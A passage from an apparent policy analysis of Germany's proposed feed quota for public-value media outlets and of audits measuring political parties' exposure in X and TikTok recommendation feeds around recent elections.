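Concentration law, which limits how much of the audience one company may control, also avoids judgements about individual opinions. But Mafi Gudarzi sees no sound way to convert a network's monthly users into a share of the television audience. Mafi Gudarzi also argues that splitting up a large network would achieve little if every successor ranked posts for engagement, because the smaller networks could narrow what people see just as much.

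That argument is convincing for the effects of engagement ranking but not for an owner's power. If five independent companies each had a fifth of the users, an owner who boosted one party could directly affect only that fifth. Concentration law is therefore better suited to addressing deliberate political influence than the side effects of personalisation.

Lawmakers could also adapt the rule that makes large television groups give airtime to independent producers. The equivalent on a platform would be a feed that an outside organisation ranks by its own criteria. Bluesky, a smaller social network, has let users choose feeds built by others since 2023. If the large networks had to allow this too, several organisations could rank the same posts differently, and no regulator would need to decide how much exposure each party deserves. But most users might never leave the default feed.

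## Would the German states' proposed feed quota create an airtime duty?

The German states' 2026 draft would not create an airtime duty, because it would reserve part of each feed for certain kinds of outlet and give parties, unions and churches no claim to that space. On platforms such as Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and Google Discover, at least every fifth recommendation would have to point to an outlet with public-value status, a status for those that contribute especially to diversity. The quota is in Part 2 of the proposed Digital Media Treaty (Digitale-Medien-Staatsvertrag), a planned revision of the Interstate Media Treaty. *Neue Regeln für große Plattformen* (2026), an article by Volker Nünning in the trade union ver.di's media magazine *Menschen Machen Medien*, describes the main provisions.

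### The rule for smart TVs

The quota builds on section 84 of the present treaty, which governs user interfaces such as the start screen of a smart TV. Few people will look for a regional channel three menus down, so section 84 requires broadcasting as a whole to be directly accessible from the first screen. Among broadcast channels, it requires some to be easy to find: the public broadcasters' channels, the private channels that have to carry regional windows, and other private channels that contribute especially to the diversity of opinions and offerings. A similar rule covers apps such as the public broadcasters' video libraries. The 2020 bill on the treaty in Berlin's parliament, the Abgeordnetenhaus, described the reform as strengthening broadcasters' rights against platforms and intermediaries.

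The state media authorities choose the other private outlets for three years at a time and publish a list. They consider how much news and regional information an outlet carries, how much it produces itself, and how accessible its content is to people with disabilities. They also look at its ratio of trained staff to trainees, its share of European works, and its programmes for young people. None of these criteria concerns political opinion.

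A requirement that content be "easy to find" makes sense for a screen whose layout stays the same from day to day. In a feed, one swipe removes the top post, so a rule about position has little lasting effect. The draft therefore sets how often the content must appear.

### From key points to a consultation draft

In February 2025, the Rundfunkkommission, in which the sixteen states coordinate their media policy, asked for reform proposals. Its officials replied with a numbered list, *Vorschläge und Optionen für ein Maßnahmenpaket zur Sicherung der kommunikativen Grundlagen* (Rundfunkkommission, 2025), and noted that the proposals needed further discussion. On 22 October 2025, the commission adopted key points in Mainz, published as *Eckpunkte Digitale Medien-Staatsvertrag (DMStV)* (Rundfunkkommission, 2025). In them, the states call the German media order one of the most diverse in the world,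 but they still wanted to secure diversity of opinion, help journalism pay for itself and make supervision more effective, as Meese (2025) reports in *Broadcasting Commission publishes key points for new state digital media treaty*.

The states divided the reform into two parts, and the feed quota belongs to Part 2, which is much less advanced than Part 1. Schleswig-Holstein's government informed its parliament about Part 1 in July (Landesregierung Schleswig-Holstein, *Vorbereitung eines Neunten Staatsvertrags zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge*, 2026), and Berlin's government approved its own parliamentary paper in August (Senat von Berlin, *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge*, 2026). Part 1 also changes section 84, by adding a duty concerning logos.

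When the digital trade association BVDW commented on Part 2 in May 2026, the key points provided only for evaluating and developing the existing public-value criteria. The Rundfunkkommission made a further decision in September, when taz's *Staatsvertrag zu KI-Plattformen* (2026) reported that the states also wanted to regulate providers of AI-based information systems. The consultation draft followed in October, and comments on it appeared throughout November.

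As of early December 2026, the quota is only a proposal. The sixteen state governments must agree on a final treaty text, and then all sixteen state parliaments must approve it, though they normally cannot amend it. A single state can therefore stop the treaty. In December 2020 the premier of Saxony-Anhalt withdrew from the state's parliament a treaty to raise the broadcasting fee, and the increase could not take effect anywhere in Germany until the Federal Constitutional Court intervened.

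### What would change in the feed

In their explanatory notes, the states say the draft aims to counter a "flattening" and "homogenisation" of the media landscape. They argue that recommendation algorithms tend to favour particularly sensational or emotional content and push careful journalism aside. The draft would therefore require platforms to insert individual items from public-value outlets at fixed intervals.

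Outlets with the status would have to provide their items in machine-readable form, and platforms would have to make sure their algorithms can process the label. When a regional newspaper posts a video about a hospital closure, for example, the recommender system would use the label to identify the video as counting towards the quota. The platform could still decide which users see that video and which see one from ZDF instead.

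Someone who watches ninety 20-second TikTok videos in half an hour would see at least 18 from public-value outlets, totaling six minutes. A fixed rhythm also suggests that the quota applies to each user's feed. If so, a platform could not comply by showing some users only news and the rest none.

The exact positions of public-value items also affect their exposure. In a feed of ten posts, with the logarithmic weights used earlier for the exposure share, two such items get about 15 percent of the total exposure at ranks 5 and 10, and about 30 percent at ranks 1 and 6. Both feeds meet a quota of one in five, so a platform that wants to keep its engagement high has a reason to place the public-value item late in each group of five.

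Users could prefer or hide particular sources. They could also switch off the automatic insertion, according to the state chancellery of Rhineland-Palatinate, which chairs the Rundfunkkommission, in a statement to Menschen Machen Medien. This opt-out answers Cornils and Liesem's objection to rules without one, but it also limits the quota's effect. If public-value outlets now make up 5 percent of everyone's recommendations and a quarter of users switch the quota off, the average share rises to 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 5 = 16.25 percent. The users who distrust established media most will probably see no change.

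The right to hide sources can also make the protected part of the feed more one-sided. A user who hides every public-value outlet except one with a strong political line might fill the whole quota with that outlet. Television viewers can also watch a single channel all evening, but a full-range channel must give significant groups a say in its own programme.

### Who would qualify

The draft gives the favoured outlets a new name, "Angebote mit vielfaltsförderndem Mehraufwand", roughly "offerings that make an extra effort for diversity". Some would get this status by law, and others would have to apply to the state media authorities for it.

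| Outlets | Route to the status | Have the states agreed? |
|---|---|---|
| Public broadcasters' channels and online services | Automatic | Included in the draft |
| RTL and Sat.1, because they must carry regional windows | Automatic | Included in the draft |
| Digital press outlets that accept the Press Council's code and complaints procedure | Automatic | Not yet |
| Other journalistic-editorial offerings that contribute especially to diversity | Application | Included in the draft |

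Applicants would have to show investment in diversity, for instance in news, documentaries, regional and local information, editorial staff and accessibility. The present criteria for television mostly concern what an outlet airs, while the new ones depend more on what it spends. Comparing the amounts spent will favour large companies, while comparing shares of budget will favour small newsrooms. Suppose a local news site spends 250,000 euros of its 300,000-euro budget on reporting, and a television group spends 20 million of its billion-euro budget. The group spends 80 times as much, but that is only 2 percent of its budget, compared with 83 percent for the local site.

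The media lawyer Jan Christopher Kalbhenn thinks the states should definitely try the extension to feeds, because platforms have more and more power over opinion. In his view, the criteria are quantitative and involve no political assessment, so a right-wing outlet could get the status if it met them and applied.

Jörg Frederik Ferreau, also a media lawyer, agrees that the status must not depend on an outlet's political leaning, because press freedom includes the freedom to take a political line. A partisan outlet does not breach journalistic principles if it researches its reports carefully and labels its commentary. But Ferreau sees a legal problem in awarding the status automatically, because a newspaper that accepts the Press Council's code does not necessarily invest more in diversity, and neither does a public entertainment channel such as Neo. If such outlets get the status without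 a check while others have to prove their case, the law may breach the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment.

Under the press rule still in dispute, the tabloid *Bild* would qualify automatically because it accepts the Press Council's procedure, even though it has regularly topped the Council's list of public reprimands. A careful local blog outside the Council's system would have to apply.

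Private broadcasters have an interest in the plan because two of their largest channels would qualify by law and many others could apply. Their association, VAUNET, welcomed what was known of the draft in September and saw "important impulses" for the future of private media. Bernhard Rohleder, the chief executive of the digital association Bitkom (2026), called adapting the treaty to the digital media world "overdue", a view compatible with opposing a quota. BVDW objects to national rules for foreign platforms on EU-law grounds, but it also wants a framework that encourages investment.

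The states have not settled the size of the quota or the rule for the press. If the quota fell from one in five recommended items to one in ten, the TikTok user would get nine public-value videos in half an hour instead of 18. The states also have not decided whether the recommended items must focus on content that is particularly important for forming opinions. Without such a focus, a platform could fill the quota with recipes, crime series and football.

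### Links to articles outside the platform

A second rule would help outlets whether or not they have public-value status. Platforms would always have to let users link, free of charge, to journalistic-editorial offerings, including articles behind a paywall. They could not reduce a post's visibility because it contains such a link. The states argue that restrictions on links deprive publishers of visits and therefore of the income that pays for their journalism.

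Suppose a platform halves the score of every post with an outgoing link. Under the present section 94, the platform could publish this criterion, and a newspaper would have to prove that the criterion unfairly hindered it. Under the draft, the newspaper would only have to show that the link caused the reduction. The platform could still rank the post low if it expected users to ignore it.

The initiative Save Social wants the rule to cover all links so that associations, artists and private individuals can also distribute their content freely. This demand is closer to the concerns behind the airtime duty than the draft is. Under the draft, a union's post linking to a newspaper report about its strike would seem to be protected, because the rule depends on where the link leads. A post linking to the strike demands on the union's own website would be protected only if that page counted as a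 journalistic-editorial offering.

### How a platform could meet the quota and leave a group unheard

A feed of 50 recommendations might include ten from public-value outlets: four football reports from regional newspapers, three clips from an RTL talent show, two ZDF comedy sketches and one *Tagesschau* report about a storm. This feed would meet the quota without any political or social group speaking in it, at least if the quota does not focus on opinion-forming content, which is still undecided.

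Suppose the states adopt that focus, and all ten items are about a proposed rent cap. The outlets behind them have published 20 interviews, ten with tenants' associations and ten with landlords'. If the recommender system predicts that users will react more strongly to angry tenants, it may pick ten interviews with tenants and none with landlords. The user then hears only one side, even though each outlet has offered a balanced range and the platform has met the quota.

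This can happen because broadcasters' diversity duties apply to their programmes over time, while a feed takes single items from them. The editors may have planned the second interview as a reply to the first, but the platform does not have to show both. Extending public-value status to feeds therefore does not extend the broadcasters' internal pluralism to them.

The groups' own posts would not count towards the quota either. A campaign video by the Greens is not a journalistic-editorial offering, and the present treaty bars parties from holding a broadcasting licence. Media that belong to other groups, such as a church's news site or a union's magazine, might meet the criteria. Ver.di's magazine, *Menschen Machen Medien*, could presumably apply. The union would then have an outlet in the public-value pool, although no platform would have to choose its articles over ZDF's. The magazine's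 report on the draft is Nünning's journalism, not a statement of the union's position. Ver.di also has a stake in the rule for the press, because its journalists' section is one of the organisations behind the Press Council.

Schulz, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) commented on the draft in November for the Hans Bredow Institute, in *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf der Rundfunkkommission für einen Digitalen Medien-Staatsvertrag Teil 2*. In 2020 Dreyer and Schulz had criticised the present ban on discrimination for not defining the share an outlet ought to have. The quota sets a share for public-value outlets as a class, which makes it much easier to apply than the word "adequate" in section 59, but it doesn't set one for any particular outlet or for a political group.

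The states could turn the quota into something like an airtime duty by dividing the reserved places among political and social groups. They would then need the list of groups and the baseline that a literal duty requires, and someone would have to decide which group gets a say in each news item. The criteria would also have to take political leaning into account. The proposed criteria ignore it, which Kalbhenn and Ferreau treat as a safeguard against political influence. For the same reason, the proposed quota cannot guarantee any political camp a hearing.

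Even so, the quota might show significant groups to some users who now see almost no news. If one in ten public-value items contained an interview with a party, union or employers' association, the TikTok user would come across one or two such interviews in half an hour. That would be a side effect of seeing more journalism, and no group could demand to be included.

The proposal is closer to Mafi Gudarzi's idea of showing randomly drawn journalistic reports next to political posts, but it is less strict. Under the draft, a platform could follow a misleading post about migration with an unrelated public-value item, such as one about gardening. It could also choose the item by predicted engagement, a selection method the states regard as part of the problem.

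### The media councils' proposal

In 2026, the decision-making councils of the state media authorities instead proposed a positive diversity duty for intermediaries. Depending on the state, council members are delegates from churches, unions and other groups, people elected by the state parliament, or a mixture of both. *Demokratie unter Druck*, a press release from die medienanstalten, argues that global platforms, algorithms and AI are fundamentally changing how people inform themselves and form political opinions.

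Section 94 imposes a negative duty, because a platform complies as long as it does not discriminate. A positive duty would require the platform to contribute to diversity itself. In the rent example, a regulator could then ask why the feed showed ten interviews with tenants and none with landlords, even though all ten came from public-value outlets. The regulator could also consider posts by associations, scientists or ordinary users, which do not count towards the quota.

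Such a duty could therefore come much closer to the airtime duty, but it would not have to. Lawmakers might require a platform to show a range of sources, show a range of opinions or give particular groups a say, and each rule would call for a different ranking. If they also let platforms comply by paying for media content, as Schmiege of the Bavarian authority has suggested, a platform that financed a local newsroom might not have to change its feed.

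Mafi Gudarzi's objection to vague general clauses would also apply to the positive duty. The quota avoids much of this problem because an engineer can program "every fifth recommendation". The two proposals could complement each other, with the quota ensuring that journalism appears in the feed and the positive duty applying to the mix within it. But the positive duty would again raise the question of how much space each opinion deserves.

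### Is public-value content "state-approved"?

The US government has reportedly criticized the quota as a threat to free speech. According to ZUERST!'s *Digitale-Medien-Staatsvertrag* (2026), an article in a far-right German magazine, the State Department asked how the authorities would stop the preference for public-value outlets from becoming a tool of censorship. It warned that a class of state-recommended news providers could emerge, and wanted the states to strengthen user choice and transparency instead. It also said it would resist the rules if they affected Americans' free speech. The article opens by accusing the German government of censorship, so its summary of the American text should be read with caution.

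Under the draft, an outlet would apply for the status, a media authority would check its investments, and the platform would later choose among whatever the outlet publishes. No official would see or approve individual reports beforehand, even if a newspaper with the status attacked the government every day. Outlets without the status could still publish on the platform and appear in the other four fifths of the recommendations. An outlet that the authority rejected could challenge the decision in an administrative court.

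The charge is stronger when it concerns the choice of outlets. The states would write the public broadcasters, RTL and Sat.1 into the treaty without any independent body assessing them. Ferreau's proposal to examine each case individually would reduce this political influence, but it would also give the media authorities more decisions to make. Automatic status for members of the Press Council's system would give the authorities fewer decisions, because it would leave the choice partly to a body run by publishers and journalists. However, it would also involve the unequal treatment that Ferreau criticises.

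Investment figures leave little room for political favouritism, though someone still has to decide which programmes count as news or documentaries. The power to withdraw the status is more sensitive. An authority could withdraw it if, for example, an outlet seriously and persistently violated journalistic principles. To apply this test, regulators would have to judge the quality of reporting, and a partisan outlet that gets many complaints would have more reason to worry than a cautious one. The words "seriously" and "persistently" set a high threshold, much like the courts' threshold for the broadcasting fee, but an outlet that depends on the quota for its audience may become more careful long before reaching it.

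ZUERST! also argues that there can be no talk of the authorities' independence, because state parliaments appoint some or all members of the media councils, which elect the authorities' heads. This conclusion goes too far. The appointment procedure is reasonable to question, but a member elected by parliament is not necessarily a politician or bound by a party's instructions, and the Constitutional Court has limited the number of people close to the State on ZDF's councils.

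The same draft would give the authorities' heads more power. Menschen Machen Medien's *Medienaufsicht regelt* (2026) reports that the commissions for youth protection and media concentration would become advisory bodies and the heads would take the decisions. Critics have objected to the new structure. The change would matter less for public-value status if the ZAK kept deciding such cases, since it already consists of the authorities' heads. But as the heads gain power, the independence of the whole system would depend more on how the states appoint them.

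Outlets without the status would also lose some reach. Suppose public-value outlets now supply five of every 100 recommendations, other journalism supplies five, and everything else supplies 90. To reach 20, the platform must remove 15 of the other 95. If it cuts those 95 proportionally, other journalism falls from five to about 4.2, a loss of 16 percent. If the platform wants to keep total news low, it could instead drop all five recommendations from other journalism and take only ten from entertainment and private posts. The draft's ban on demoting posts for their links would not prevent this, because the platform would be making room for the quota rather than punishing a link.

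## What have audits found about the reach of parties in feeds?

Before the federal election of February 2025, X and TikTok showed artificial accounts far more of the AfD than its share of posts would suggest, and often much less of the centrist parties. This result comes mainly from sock-puppet audits, in which researchers run such accounts and record what the platform shows them. Data from real TikTok users do not clearly show the same tilt.

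A party can dominate a feed because the ranking favours it, because users choose it, because it posts a lot or in a style that spreads well, or because its supporters like and share its posts. These causes overlap, since a ranking that counts likes favours a party whose supporters often like its posts. The cause would matter for a finding of discrimination but not for a breach of the airtime duty.

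### X before the 2025 election

For *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election*, Prama, Bagchi and colleagues (2025) created two accounts that followed the same 64 leading politicians, seven to nine from each of eight parties (counting the CDU and CSU separately). They wanted to test what X would show users who followed the parties about equally. From 3 to 31 January 2025, they saved the first 35 posts in each account's For You feed every half hour, about 47,000 posts per account. They also collected the posts of 436 German politicians to compare how much each party posted with how often its posts appeared in the feeds.

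| Party | Share of politicians' posts on X | Share of politicians' posts in the feed | Feed share ÷ post share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfD | 15.2% | 37.9% | 2.5 |
| BSW | 1.4% | 10.6% | 7.6 |
| CDU | 13.5% | 9.9% | 0.7 |
| Greens | 23.3% | 5.2% | 0.2 |
| SPD | 12.5% | 1% | 0.1 |

These shares cover only posts by politicians, and most of the feed came from other people. Elon Musk, who owns X and supports the AfD, appeared most often, followed by the American far-right broadcaster Alex Jones and two AfD politicians. AfD members and supporters of the AfD, far-right ideology or conspiracy theories made up 48 percent of appearances by the 100 most frequent accounts. Counting posts by viewpoint rather than by author would therefore probably give the AfD's side an even larger lead.

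The Greens posted more than the AfD but appeared far less, so the number of posts cannot explain these gaps. The choice of accounts to follow was almost even, so it cannot explain them either. Engagement explains part of the result. AfD posts received more likes and reposts than other parties' posts, and their engagement in January, after Musk publicly endorsed the party on 20 December, was about twice its level between mid-November and mid-December. DFRLab's *The Musk Effect* (2025) attributes much of the AfD's engagement on X to exchanges between Musk and the party's leader, Alice Weidel, and notes that many English-language accounts were involved. A ranking that counts all likes equally would promote posts partly because people who cannot vote in Germany liked them.

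Prama and colleagues then tested whether engagement alone explained how often posts appeared. Their statistical model controlled for views, likes, reposts, quotes and replies, and for whether the test account followed the author. An AfD post still appeared about 1.1 more times per account than these factors predicted, and a BSW post about four more times. The SPD and the Greens had no significant advantage. But the CSU's advantage was 1.3, slightly larger than the AfD's, which fits poorly with the idea that the ranking favours extreme parties.

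The model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in how often posts appeared, and still explains 6 percent without party affiliation. It doesn't account for the posts' subjects. If the AfD posted more about migration and many users were interested in migration, for example, an apparent advantage for the party could be due to the subject. The two accounts' feeds were nearly identical, so the study covers roughly one kind of user. The study predates the Grok-based ranking code that X published in January 2026, so a new audit could give different results.

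### Young users' feeds on TikTok and other platforms

*Digitalisiert, politisiert, polarisiert?* (Verwiebe, Philipp and colleagues, 2025), a University of Potsdam study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, used 268 accounts posing as users aged 21 to 25: 72 on TikTok, 80 on YouTube, 50 on Instagram and 66 on X. Each account spent about an hour a day on its platform from 22 January until election day on 23 February. On the three video platforms, if a video's description contained one of an account's keywords, the account watched it to the end, or for two minutes if it was longer, and then had a 25 percent chance of liking it. The largest group, with 120 accounts, had neutral political keywords, such as the German words for "politics" and "election campaign". Another 45 accounts responded only to subjects such as dogs and comedy.

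On TikTok, the first video with the hashtag #afd appeared after an average of 11 to 12 minutes. The first SPD hashtag took about 70 minutes and the first FDP hashtag more than 90. AfD hashtags also made up over half of all party hashtags in the TikTok feeds and at least 40 percent on the other platforms. These figures include attacks on the AfD, because a hashtag shows only what a post is about.

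A second comparison counts by author. It sets the videos that official party accounts uploaded to TikTok against those that reached the test feeds.

| Party | Share of uploaded party videos | Share of party videos in the feeds |
|---|---|---|
| AfD | 21.5% | 37.4% |
| BSW | 3.1% | 8.3% |
| CDU/CSU | 17.1% | 4.9% |
| FDP | 7.6% | 1.4% |
| Greens | 16.8% | 6.3% |
| Left | 9.7% | 27.6% |
| SPD | 24.1% | 14.1% |

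Upload volume again does not explain the result. Neither does a simple preference for right-wing parties, because the Left nearly tripled its share. The two successful parties also got their exposure in different ways. Weidel's own account supplied 87 percent of the AfD's appearances, and each AfD video in the feeds appeared about 14 times on average. The Left had more distinct videos in the feeds, but each appeared only about seven times.

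The SPD's share of uploads is a questionable baseline for judging whether TikTok's feed is biased against it. The party and its politicians had hundreds of accounts, and only about one in 14 of their videos reached any test feed. If little-known members of parliament post many videos that few people want to watch, the party's share of uploads rises and the feed looks more biased against it.

The SPD videos that did reach the feeds averaged more views and likes than the AfD's, but fewer comments. Verwiebe and colleagues suggest that comments may help explain the AfD's success, but this explanation does not work for the Left, whose videos averaged the fewest comments of any party's. The CDU/CSU's videos had by far the fewest likes, which may help explain why they rarely appeared. These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the ranking, because being recommended also brings videos views and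 likes.

The audit's design may have helped the AfD. In a sample of 30 TikTok videos per party, the AfD and the BSW used hashtags more often than the Greens and the FDP. Accounts that respond to words in the description would therefore watch more AfD videos, which TikTok could treat as interest in the party. The audit also used 24 accounts with right-wing interests and 19 with left-wing ones, but this difference is too small to explain much.

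The Potsdam researchers' 66 accounts on X provide a check on Prama and colleagues. In their feeds, the AfD supplied 24 percent of the posts from official party accounts, the Greens 19 percent and the SPD 6 percent. The AfD is again first and the SPD again has a low share, but the Greens' share is more than three times as high as in the two-account test. The studies covered overlapping weeks but used different lists of politicians, and the Potsdam accounts clicked on posts and liked some of them. Such differences in design can evidently determine whether a party appears severely under-exposed or well represented.

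### Supporters who post on a party's behalf

A party's official accounts supply only some of the content that promotes it. *Does the TikTok feed lean right?* reports an audit that used 78 automated accounts before three state elections in 2024 and the federal election in 2025. The automated accounts showed no party preference, and political content made up 4 to 10 percent of the 561,000 videos they received. That content was more likely to come from or support the AfD than moderate parties. The study links this advantage to viral videos and to "multiplier networks", in which other accounts spread a party's message.

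The University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election* reports a similar conclusion from almost 48,000 TikTok videos posted in February 2025. The researchers counted party names in hashtags and found that ordinary users, rather than the AfD itself, produced most of the party's visibility. Supporters who make their own videos can thus give a party a large presence even if the ranking treats every video alike. An authority that counts only official accounts would miss much of the AfD's reach.

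### Do angry videos explain the reach?

Solovev, Drolsbach and colleagues examined the style of parties' posts in *TikTok Rewards Divisive Political Messaging During the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025). They collected 25,292 videos posted between May 2024 and election day by 727 accounts of politicians, parties and parliamentary groups. They used software to transcribe the videos and language models to label emotions and any hostility towards other groups. Twenty German speakers checked a sample of 100 videos.

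Videos that expressed hostility towards another group had 37 percent more views and 79 percent more comments than otherwise similar videos. Videos that expressed disgust had about 50 percent more views. The videos in which politicians seemed most relatable had 37 percent fewer views than those in which they seemed least relatable. About 78 percent of AfD videos and 61 percent of the Left's contained hostility towards another group, compared with 49 percent across all parties.

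Style gives the AfD and the Left some advantage, but not enough to explain their lead. If hostility adds 37 percent to a video's views, a party that uses it in 78 percent of its videos gets only about 9 percent more views than one that uses it in 49 percent. After the researchers accounted for style and length, AfD videos still had 128 percent more views than SPD videos, and the Left's had 125 percent more. Most of the gap must come from something else, such as a larger following, more active supporters, visual elements that a transcript misses, or the ranking.

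The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the algorithm's effect from users' preferences. People may watch and share hostile videos more than other videos on any platform, including one with a chronological feed. The 2026 journal version has a more cautious title, *Engagement with political videos on TikTok during the 2025 German federal election*, which describes the evidence better.

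### What real TikTok users saw

Real users' watch histories do not support the idea that TikTok pushes right-wing content on everyone. *Political content and news exposure of German TikTok users*, by Wedel, Pfiffner and colleagues, analysed histories that 624 people downloaded from the app and donated before the 2025 election. On average, political content made up 5 percent of the videos in the two months before the vote, and established news media about 1 percent. Most of the political videos matched users' reported political preferences. The researchers found no clear evidence that the algorithm favoured extreme content, and no disproportionate amount of populist or right-wing content.

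The people who donated their data were not typical voters. The University of Zurich's *Political content on tiktok* (2025) reports that most of the 681 users in a newspaper and broadcaster analysis, which drew on the same project, said they had voted for the Greens or the Left. A feed that follows its user's tastes would show these people plenty of left-wing content, so their histories cannot rule out that feeds tilt to the right for new or undecided users.

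Studies using artificial accounts and studies of established users' feeds can both be correct. An artificial account starts with no history and receives what spreads well among users in general, whereas an established user's feed reflects months of choices. Even among bot studies, findings differ on what accounts are shown at first. Bruns's conference notes, *Supply and Demand of Political Content on TikTok in Germany* (2025), mention one German test in which TikTok recommended the AfD more than any other party, and another in which it did so only for right-leaning accounts.

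Little of the political content in the donated histories comes from parties. Influencers and other unofficial channels reached more people than politicians and parties did, the Stuttgarter Zeitung reported. An exposure share based on official accounts would therefore cover a small part of the political content many users see.

### Global Witness and the choice of yardstick

The most widely reported German test was one of the smallest. In February 2025 the campaign group Global Witness set up three accounts on each of TikTok, X and Instagram. It used them to follow the four largest parties and their leaders, opened several posts from each, and recorded the political content that the platforms recommended. On TikTok, 78 percent of the political posts from accounts the testers did not follow supported the AfD, and on X 64 percent did, according to Kowatek's *Study of TikTok, X ‘For You’ feeds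 in Germany*, a repost of a TechCrunch article. The AfD was polling at about 20 percent at the time.

The test accounts followed each side evenly, so user choice is unlikely to explain the result, but the test did not control for how much each side posted or how actively its supporters engaged. Three accounts per platform are also too few to show how much feeds vary.

Nieman Lab, a Harvard site that covers journalism, reported the test's broader figures for right-leaning content: 74 percent on TikTok, 72 percent on X and 59 percent on Instagram. These figures are less striking given that the CDU/CSU and the AfD together won about 64 percent of the votes for the four parties that the accounts followed. If content favouring the CDU counts as right-leaning, Instagram's figure was slightly below that vote share. The AfD's own figures on TikTok and X would still be far above any baseline based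 on votes.

Democracy Reporting International, another non-governmental organisation, tested TikTok and Instagram before the same election. It also found that the platforms prioritised extreme right-wing content regardless of a user's interests, but it could not determine why.

### What the American audits add

American researchers have separated some of these explanations more clearly. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024), in *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, ran 120 accounts on X from early October to mid-November 2024, around the US presidential election. Thirty accounts followed nobody, and three other groups of 30 followed left-leaning, right-leaning or balanced sets of media and politicians. None of the accounts liked or clicked on anything, so the researchers could see what X recommended before likes or clicks shaped the feed. They recorded 9.79 million posts and gave more weight to those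 near the top of the feed.

In the feeds of accounts that followed nobody, the 20 most recommended accounts included more right-leaning than left-leaning ones. The right-leaning accounts had 30 percent of the top 20's weighted exposure, and the left-leaning accounts had 13 percent. User choice cannot explain this difference, but more posts or stronger engagement on the right could. Accounts that followed a balanced set of users received a roughly even mix. In Germany, by contrast, following all parties almost equally did not produce a balanced feed on X.

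*TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) used TikTok accounts trained to have opposite party preferences. Each account first watched up to 400 videos favouring one party, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. The researchers repeated this over 27 weeks with accounts located in New York, Texas and Georgia, and analysed 323 successful runs. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*.

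Republican accounts on TikTok received about 11.8 percent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts saw about 7.5 percent more content from the other side than Republican accounts did. The difference remained after the researchers accounted for likes, comments, shares, views and follower numbers. The mirrored training also makes differences in user behaviour an unlikely cause. The study therefore comes closer than the German ones to showing an effect of the ranking itself, though Republican creators may still have made more videos of the kind that TikTok recommends. The researchers could classify only videos with an English transcript, which made up less than a quarter of the distinct videos recommended.

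The tilt may not have lasted. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran accounts in the United States in September 2025 and January 2026. Accounts interested in only one side's politics were treated similarly, whether that side was left or right. Four accounts that watched and liked both sides received mostly left-leaning political videos, and the share of these videos rose from about 85 to 90 percent over the test. That sample is very small, and the researchers think current events may explain the result. Even so, a tilt found in one election campaign may not exist in the next.

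Twitter's own 2021 study, on which Ye and colleagues modelled their measure of amplification, compared users of the ranked feed with a randomly chosen group who had kept a chronological one. The ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries, with Germany the exception. Twitter has since changed its name, owner and algorithm, so the result is now only of historical interest.

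### An experiment that changed the ranking

Audits show what appears in a feed, but not whether it changes anyone's mind. Germain Gauthier and three fellow economists tested for that effect on X in 2023 and published the results in *Nature* in 2026. They randomly assigned almost 5,000 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Because the assignment was random, differences between the groups' political views at the end could not come from users' earlier preferences or from what politicians posted.

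Users who moved from the chronological to the ranked feed became more conservative in their policy priorities and in their views on the criminal investigations of Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party loyalty and their hostility towards the other side did not measurably change. The ranked feed showed more conservative content and fewer posts from traditional media. Users who moved in the opposite direction did not become less conservative. The researchers say this is partly because the ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they returned to a chronological feed.

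This is strong evidence that a ranking can influence political opinion, and a regulator would need such evidence to enforce a ban on highly unbalanced influence. It also suggests that the option of a feed without profiling may not undo the effect for users who already follow accounts because of the ranking. The experiment does not show that X deliberately favoured conservatives, because a ranking that only rewards engagement could have the same effect. It also does not show that rankings on other platforms have this effect, and a 2020 experiment that replaced the ranked feed on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological one found no significant change in political attitudes.

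### Would any of these feeds breach an airtime duty?

The table compares the Potsdam figures with the party baselines discussed earlier (equal shares, votes, seats and graduated equality). It uses the 2025 election result and again counts a party's exposure as adequate if it reaches four fifths of the party's baseline.

| Party | Share of party videos in TikTok feeds | Too low under | Share of party posts in X feeds | Too low under |
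|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDU/CSU | 4.9% | all four | 18.3% | votes, seats, graduated equality |
| AfD | 37.4% | none | 23.6% | none |
| SPD | 14.1% | seats | 6.5% | all four |
| Greens | 6.3% | all four | 18.6% | none |
| Left | 27.6% | none | 11.6% | none |
| BSW | 8.3% | equal shares | 4.7% | equal shares, graduated equality |
| FDP | 1.4% | equal shares, votes, graduated equality | 16.8% | none |

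Three results hold under all four baselines. The CDU/CSU and the Greens had too little exposure in the TikTok feeds, and the SPD had too little in Prama and colleagues' X feeds, where its share was 1 percent. The CDU/CSU and the Greens also fall short on TikTok when compared with their share of uploaded videos, as does the SPD on X when compared with its 14 percent share of followed politicians. During the campaign, a regulator would have had only the result of the 2021 election, which the SPD won, and the party's shortfall would have been larger against that baseline.

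If German law applied an airtime duty to each new user's feed and counted only official accounts, these audits would be good initial evidence of a breach.

The case is much weaker if the duty applies to all users' feeds together. The videos that reached the Potsdam TikTok accounts had 335 million views in total across TikTok. The AfD's videos had 19 percent of those views, close to its share of the vote, and the SPD's had 21 percent. But the CDU/CSU's had only 5 percent and the Greens' 7 percent, so the use of artificial accounts does not seem to be the only cause of their shortfall. These figures leave out videos that never reached a test feed and include views from outside Germany.

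Even a clear shortfall in a party's reach would not show that TikTok or X treated it unfairly. The German studies largely rule out the number of posts as the explanation, and their use of similar artificial accounts makes user choice less likely. But they cannot separate the effect of the ranking from that of supporters' engagement, so TikTok could still argue that the CDU's videos had less reach because they attracted few likes.

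The studies also measure only parties, or the political left and right. They contain no exposure shares for the other groups that the airtime duty protects, such as unions and churches.

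## How could a pluralism duty for an AI-driven feed be audited?

An authority could audit such a duty by measuring each group's share of the feed and comparing it with a share the law has already set. Outside researchers can do much of the measuring with artificial accounts. To find out why a group's share is low, they need data or experiments from inside the platform, which have so far been hard to get.

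### Five sources of evidence

| Source | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
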